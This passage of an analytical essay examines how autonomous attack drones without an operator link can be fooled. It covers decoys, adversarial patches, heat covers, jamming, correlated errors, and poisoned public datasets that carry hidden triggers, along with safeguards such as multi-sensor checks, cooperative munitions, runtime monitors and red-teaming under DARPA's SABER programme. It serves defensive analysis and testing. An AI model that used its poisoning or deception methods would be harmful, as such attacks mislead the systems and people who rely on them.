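Driving is the least hostile of these settings. Lohn reports that in 2019 the Chinese company Tencent showed that a small sticker on the road could make a Tesla swerve. But few people have a reason to place such stickers, and anyone who does risks hurting strangers. High accuracy on ordinary roads is therefore a much better guide to a car's safety than accuracy on plain green trucks is to a drone's performance in war. A car can also check what its cameras detect against other sensors. If it misreads a stop sign as a speed limit sign, radar or laser sensors may still detect crossing traffic.

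Baggage screening is closer to the drone's situation because a smuggler chooses what goes into the bag and how to arrange it. But an airport can hold a suspicious bag until someone opens it, and a false alarm takes only a few minutes to resolve. It can therefore set a low alarm threshold and reject anything unfamiliar. A drone that does the same must still either strike the doubtful object or let a possible target go.

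A trick that fools a machine can also backfire by drawing the attention of people nearby. Raff and colleagues discuss a printed patch, worn on a hat, that stops a face-recognition system from identifying the wearer. A guard would probably notice the patch and look more closely at the person wearing it.

Raff and colleagues recommend that any organisation check a random sample of its model's answers by hand. The sample gives an upper limit on how many inputs could be attacks, which helps show whether a robust model is worth its drawbacks. An airport, for example, can open some of the bags its scanner has passed. The owner of a drone that strikes without a communications link usually has no such sample.

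## Which safeguards can stand in for the missing operator?

A determined enemy will sometimes fool a weapon's classifier, so an army that sends out weapons without a link to an operator needs other safeguards. The weapon can compare data from different sensors, view the target again from another side, or check its result against a second weapon's. Before launch, people can also limit what it may attack, where and for how long. An enemy can respond to all of these measures, and most of them will also stop the weapon from attacking some real targets.

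### Comparing several sensors

A second sensor exposes decoys that copy only what the first one measures. How much it helps depends on how the software combines their results. Suppose a camera and a heat sensor each accept 90% of real trucks, but the camera accepts 60% of decoys and the heat sensor accepts 20%. These numbers are invented, and the table assumes that the two sensors make independent errors.

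| Rule | Trucks accepted | Decoys accepted | To hide a truck, the enemy must beat | To pass off a decoy, the enemy must fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 90% | 60% | The camera | The camera |
| Both sensors must accept | 81% | 12% | Either sensor | Both sensors |
| One sensor is enough | 99% | 68% | Both sensors | Either sensor |

Requiring both sensors to accept a target screens out most of the decoys but makes trucks easier to hide. A truck that has stood overnight with its engine off may fail the heat check even if its crew has done nothing to hide it. If one sensor is enough, hiding becomes very difficult, but any warm object could draw an attack, whatever its shape.

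Software can also add up the evidence from both sensors, so that a very clear camera image makes up for a faint heat signature. The enemy can then concentrate on whichever sensor is easier to deceive.

A heat camera adds cost, weight and power consumption. Both sensors must also measure the same object at the same moment, or the software may combine the outline of a plywood truck with the heat of a fire beside it.

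### Looking again from another side

Checking that consecutive video frames agree is a weak safeguard, because the frames show almost the same picture. A view from a different side is more useful, because it can expose a flat imitation of a vehicle and defeats many printed patterns, which tend to work only from some directions. It helps much less against a full-size plywood howitzer, which has roughly the right shape from every side.

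The extra view takes time. A drone circling an object at 30 m a second from 200 m away needs about 10 seconds for a quarter turn and 42 seconds for a full circle. Checking ten suspicious objects would therefore take nearly two minutes with quarter turns, or seven minutes with full circles. Circling also gives soldiers on the ground longer to shoot at the drone and gives a moving truck time to reach cover.

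If the weapon needs two views before it attacks, a crew can protect a real truck by parking it against a building or under trees, where a drone can see only one side.

The weapon could also wait for the object to move before attacking. Few decoys can drive, so movement is good evidence that a vehicle is real. But many real targets are parked, and a weapon that required movement would not attack any of them.

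### Weapons that confirm each other's findings

A second weapon can provide the second view. Dunkel (2002), in *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, simulated this at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, where Jacques developed the search equations. Eight munitions searched an area of real and false targets, and their fields of view overlapped by half. Dunkel compared three arrangements:

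- With no cooperation, each munition attacked only what it had found itself.
- With cooperative attack, a munition could also attack an object that another had declared a target.
- With cooperative classification, the munitions had to look at an object more than once before any of them could attack it. The same munition could return, or another could fly over.

A munition had a 20% chance of accepting each false target it met, and an attack on a real target destroyed the target half the time. The table gives the average numbers of real targets killed and false attacks per run, in that order.

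| False target attack rate (per km²) | No cooperation | Cooperative attack | Cooperative classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.07 killed, 0 false | 1.93 killed, 0 false | 1.89 killed, 0 false |
| 0.005 | 1.79 killed, 1.28 false | 1.49 killed, 0.88 false | 1.76 killed, 0.15 false |
| 0.01 | 1.65 killed, 2.35 false | 1.32 killed, 1.65 false | 1.85 killed, 0.14 false |
| 0.02 | 1.39 killed, 3.72 false | 0 killed, 0 false | 1.78 killed, 0.41 false |

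When there were no false targets, taking extra looks wasted search time, and cooperative classification killed about 9% fewer targets than no cooperation. At a rate of 0.005 the two were practically equal. At the highest rate, with about 13 false targets for every real one, cooperative classification killed 28% more targets and made about a ninth as many false attacks. Schulz reports that Gozaydin also found that cooperative classification made the group more effective.

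Cooperative attack did worse than no cooperation. Several munitions would converge on one object, which left fewer to search. When the first munition had made a mistake, the others repeated it. At the highest rate, cooperative attack worked best when set to attack nothing.

That result depends on how Dunkel scored the runs. Dunkel optimised the settings for many kills and few false attacks, and holding fire scored best once false attacks began to outweigh kills. An army worried only about wasted munitions might keep attacking for longer, while one that expected the false targets to be civilian lorries might stop much sooner.

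Dunkel's first set of runs shows how a badly designed score can undermine a safeguard. One of its two measures gave two points for a hit on a high-priority target and one for a hit on a low-priority target, and subtracted one for a hit on anything else. Because this measure counted hits instead of kills, the settings that scored best repeatedly sent munitions at the same target. Dunkel then replaced the measure with a count of false attacks and corrected the rules the munitions used to choose their tasks.

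Settings may also fail on an unfamiliar battlefield. Dunkel reports that an earlier researcher, Gillen, optimised rules for cooperating munitions in particular scenarios and found that they generally did not carry over to others.

The simulation also made cooperation easier than it would be in practice, because every munition received every message and all targets stood still. Jamming that cuts drones off from their operator may also cut them off from one another, although a signal from a few hundred metres away is harder to jam than one from a distant control station. When the messages stop, each drone has to attack without confirmation from the others or hold fire. If the drones don't authenticate their messages, an enemy could also send false confirmations.

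Dunkel's munitions classified each object by a random draw, and the odds did not depend on the viewing angle. A false target that had fooled one munition was therefore apparently no more likely to fool the next, whereas a real decoy would be.

### Why two checks can fail together

Suppose each of two checks accepts a share q of false targets. The share that passes both is

q² + ρ × q × (1 − q)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both checks always make the same mistakes. When q is 20%, two independent checks together accept only 4% of false targets. With a correlation of 0.5 they accept 12%, and with a correlation of 1 they accept 20%, so the second check adds nothing.

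As the earlier mixture of clutter and good decoys showed, a test on ordinary scenery can hide this problem.

Two programs that use the same camera receive images with the same blur and glare. Training them on the same photographs also causes them to make the same mistakes, and even models for different sensors can have the same gap in their training data. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study of how the US Air Force should test AI, gives the example of a model that is inaccurate in freezing weather because its training data included none. If developers collect both camera and heat images at one summer exercise, the models trained on them may both do badly in snow.

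An enemy can also create a shared fault by planting corrupted examples in a public dataset. Every check trained on that dataset may then learn to fail only when the same hidden trigger appears in its input. Testing may not reveal the fault, because testers can't try every possible trigger.

A check would be more independent than a second drone with the same software if it had a different sensor, different training data and preferably a different developer. The army would then have to buy two systems and update both whenever the enemy changed its paint.

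### Limits set before launch

Planners can reduce the harm from a deceived classifier by limiting how many wrong objects the weapon could attack. The area a weapon searches is its speed multiplied by the width of the strip it can see and the time it spends searching. A drone that flies at 30 m a second and sees a strip 200 m wide searches 0.36 km² a minute.

Suppose a weapon is searching ground with no real targets, where its false target attack rate for civilian lorries is 0.05 per km². It has a 56% chance of attacking a lorry in a 45-minute search and a 16% chance in a ten-minute search. But the shorter search also covers less than a quarter of the ground where a real target might have been.

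| Limit | What it helps prevent | What it costs | How an enemy could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| One narrow target type | Attacks on lorries, tractors and other unrelated objects | Other valuable targets, and real ones that the software assigns to a similar type | Build decoys of that type, or disguise the real ones as something else |
| A small area | Attacks on anything outside it | Targets that have moved away | Fill the area with decoys, or displace it with false navigation signals |
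| A short search | False attacks that build up with time | Ground left unsearched | Keep vehicles hidden until the weapon has gone |
| Recent intelligence | Attacks on places the enemy has left | Fewer launches, and more reconnaissance | Let a real weapon be seen, then leave a decoy in its place |

Limiting a weapon to a narrow target type protects civilians better than it protects the weapon from decoys. Few civilian machines look like a HIMARS launcher, but decoy-makers copy the weapons their enemy most wants to destroy. Haun's experience in Kosovo suggests that intelligence should be no more than about six hours old, and the limit would need to be much shorter for lorries on a supply road.

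Separate software can enforce some of these limits. The National Academies describe monitors that compare an AI system's output with preset limits and take control if the system strays outside them. Such a monitor could cancel an attack outside the permitted area or after the permitted time. Paint and printed patterns don't affect it because it doesn't rely on the target's appearance. But it needs a correct position and a reliable clock, and it can't distinguish a real howitzer from a fake one inside the area.

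### Holding fire when uncertain

Allowing a weapon to attack only when its identification is certain could solve much of the problem if the software could detect uncertainty. The National Academies write that models can't robustly detect when an input falls outside the distribution of their training data. In practice, the weapon has to rely on indirect signs of uncertainty, such as a low confidence score, conflicting sensor readings or a second weapon that classifies the object differently.

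An enemy can produce these signs deliberately. In the earlier example, a weapon that needed both sensors to accept an object attacked 81% of trucks and 12% of decoys. Suppose the enemy covers its trucks with material that hides some of their heat, and the heat sensor now accepts only 30% of them. The weapon still attacks only 12% of decoys, so the rule prevents as many false attacks as before, but the share of trucks it attacks falls from 81% to 27%.

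If the army dropped the heat check, it would again accept 90% of trucks, but also 60% of decoys. The covers therefore help the enemy whichever rule the army chooses, and the enemy doesn't need to know which.

Some methods create doubt about every target at once. If a weapon must hold fire whenever it can't confirm that it is inside its permitted area, one jammer that blocks satellite navigation could protect all the trucks on a stretch of road. Camera navigation would make this tactic less effective, except over ground with few landmarks.

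How much doubt an army should tolerate depends on what else the weapon might hit. Around trenches in an area that civilians left years ago, a mistaken attack usually wastes a drone, but near a town it could kill a family. Planners could therefore set stricter rules for some areas than for others. The mission also matters, and the National Academies suggest that a targeting system may need high precision even if it misses more targets, while a surveillance system may do better with high recall. A weapon that holds fire could also do surveillance by storing the picture and position of each doubtful object and sending them if it regains its link.

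### What happens to an unused weapon?

The more often weapons hold fire, the more of them run out of fuel with a live warhead. Real munitions then come down somewhere, whereas a simulation just removes them from the count. One of the stray Ukrainian drones in Finland exploded when it hit trees.

To dispose of itself safely, a weapon needs enough energy left to reach a place without people and a reliable position fix to find that place. Its fuze, the device that sets off the warhead, must also reliably return to a safe state or destroy the weapon. Afterwards, somebody has to know where the weapon came down, so that a clearance team can deal with any remaining explosive.

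Each way of ending the flight has its own risk. Flying home saves the drone but may bring an armed weapon back to friendly troops. Self-destruction keeps the recognition model out of enemy hands but drops fragments on anyone below. If the weapon makes itself safe and lands in enemy territory, the enemy can recover its explosive, and also its recognition model unless the weapon has erased it.

Keeping energy in reserve for disposal also shortens the search, by 22% for a weapon that saves ten of its 45 minutes of fuel. A drone that has lost its position can't find an empty field, however much fuel it has left. A fuze that makes itself safe after a set time would still work, because it doesn't need a position, but only if its timer doesn't depend on satellite signals.

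### Testing against a live opponent

A red team plays the enemy and tries to make a system fail. If it succeeds, it proves that the system has a weakness, but if it fails, that is much weaker evidence that the system has none. If a weapon rejects the same decoy in all 60 trials, the decoy's true success rate is probably below 5%. But the team has not tested better decoys that it did not think of, and a real enemy would have months to look for one.

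The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons makes its operational testers responsible for evaluating these weapons in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. The National Academies recommend that these testers work closely with red teams, because testers can check a system only against known threats. Nobody can test exhaustively for hidden triggers, so the National Academies propose that testers use a simulated trigger to cause a failure and see whether the monitor detects it.

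The National Academies also reached three findings about the state of research:

- Existing studies consider attacks that need unimpeded access to the model, which the normal protections of Air Force systems should make impractical.
- Standard collections of test images are inadequate for simulating attacks in combat, and defences designed against known attacks don't work against new ones.
- Researchers don't yet understand well how such attacks affect people and AI working together.

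The finding about access is less reassuring for cheap attack drones because they regularly crash in enemy territory. According to the same chapter, an attack computed on one model may also work on another, and camouflage needs no access at all. Little is known about how people and AI work together, so nobody has a good measure of what the operator contributed, which makes any replacement hard to judge. The National Academies call for research into ways of keeping a system working under attack, "up to and including direct human intervention", but a drone loses that option when it loses its link.

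Retraining on pictures from the front keeps a weapon's recognition model current, but the enemy controls much of what appears in them. It could arrange its vehicles so that each update makes the model slightly worse at recognising them. Developers have to test each update on older pictures that the enemy could not have influenced.

### SABER

DARPA's SABER programme is the most ambitious public plan to fill these gaps. Earlier research mostly tested the model alone, in conditions the researchers controlled. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes a red team that can combine physical objects, computed attacks on the model, hacking and electronic warfare. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, told SIGNAL Media (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*) that the surroundings, sensors and data links are weak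 points, as well as the model.

The plan allows four months for preparation, nine for a self-driving ground vehicle, nine for a drone and the last two for writing up the lessons. Each vehicle goes through four experiments, with time between them for the red team to improve. In its answers to bidders' questions, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA says the teams supplying the vehicles will start giving the red team details when the programme launches. The exercises will therefore resemble an attack by a well-informed enemy.

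The ground exercise will reveal little about target recognition, because the vehicle's task is to drive across country while the red team tries to lower its average speed. The vehicle also carries an unusual range of sensors, including cameras, heat sensors, radar and laser ranging.

The drone exercise is much closer to an unsupervised weapon. Electronic warfare removes or hijacks human control, and the red team then manipulates what the drone's sensors receive. The drone has an ordinary camera and, optionally, a heat camera. The main measure is how often it fails to complete a reconnaissance or strike mission. That rate alone would not separate missed targets from false attacks, although the distinction could matter more than the overall rate.

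Bastian scores the red team with the formula

R = 1 / (θ₁ × P + θ₂ × T + θ₃ × C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so it is 0.6 if the average speed falls from 10 km/h to 6 km/h. T and C are the time and money needed to produce the attack, converted to a common scale, and the three weights add up to 1. The programme requires R to rise by 20% between the first and third experiments, and aims for a 40% rise in the fourth.

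A red team can meet the requirement without doing any more damage. With equal weights, P at 0.6, and T and C both at 0.5, R is about 1.9. If the team only gets faster, cutting T to 0.2, R rises by 23%. Speed and cost matter in war, but a higher score for the red team doesn't necessarily mean the vehicle is more vulnerable than anyone thought.

By early December 2026, contracts had been announced but no results from the exercises had become public. Besides BAE Systems, the American software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the programme began around the time of these announcements, the drone exercise will not begin before spring 2027. Bastian's slides also mark part of the work as classified, so the armies and companies that build cheap attack drones may never see some of the findings.
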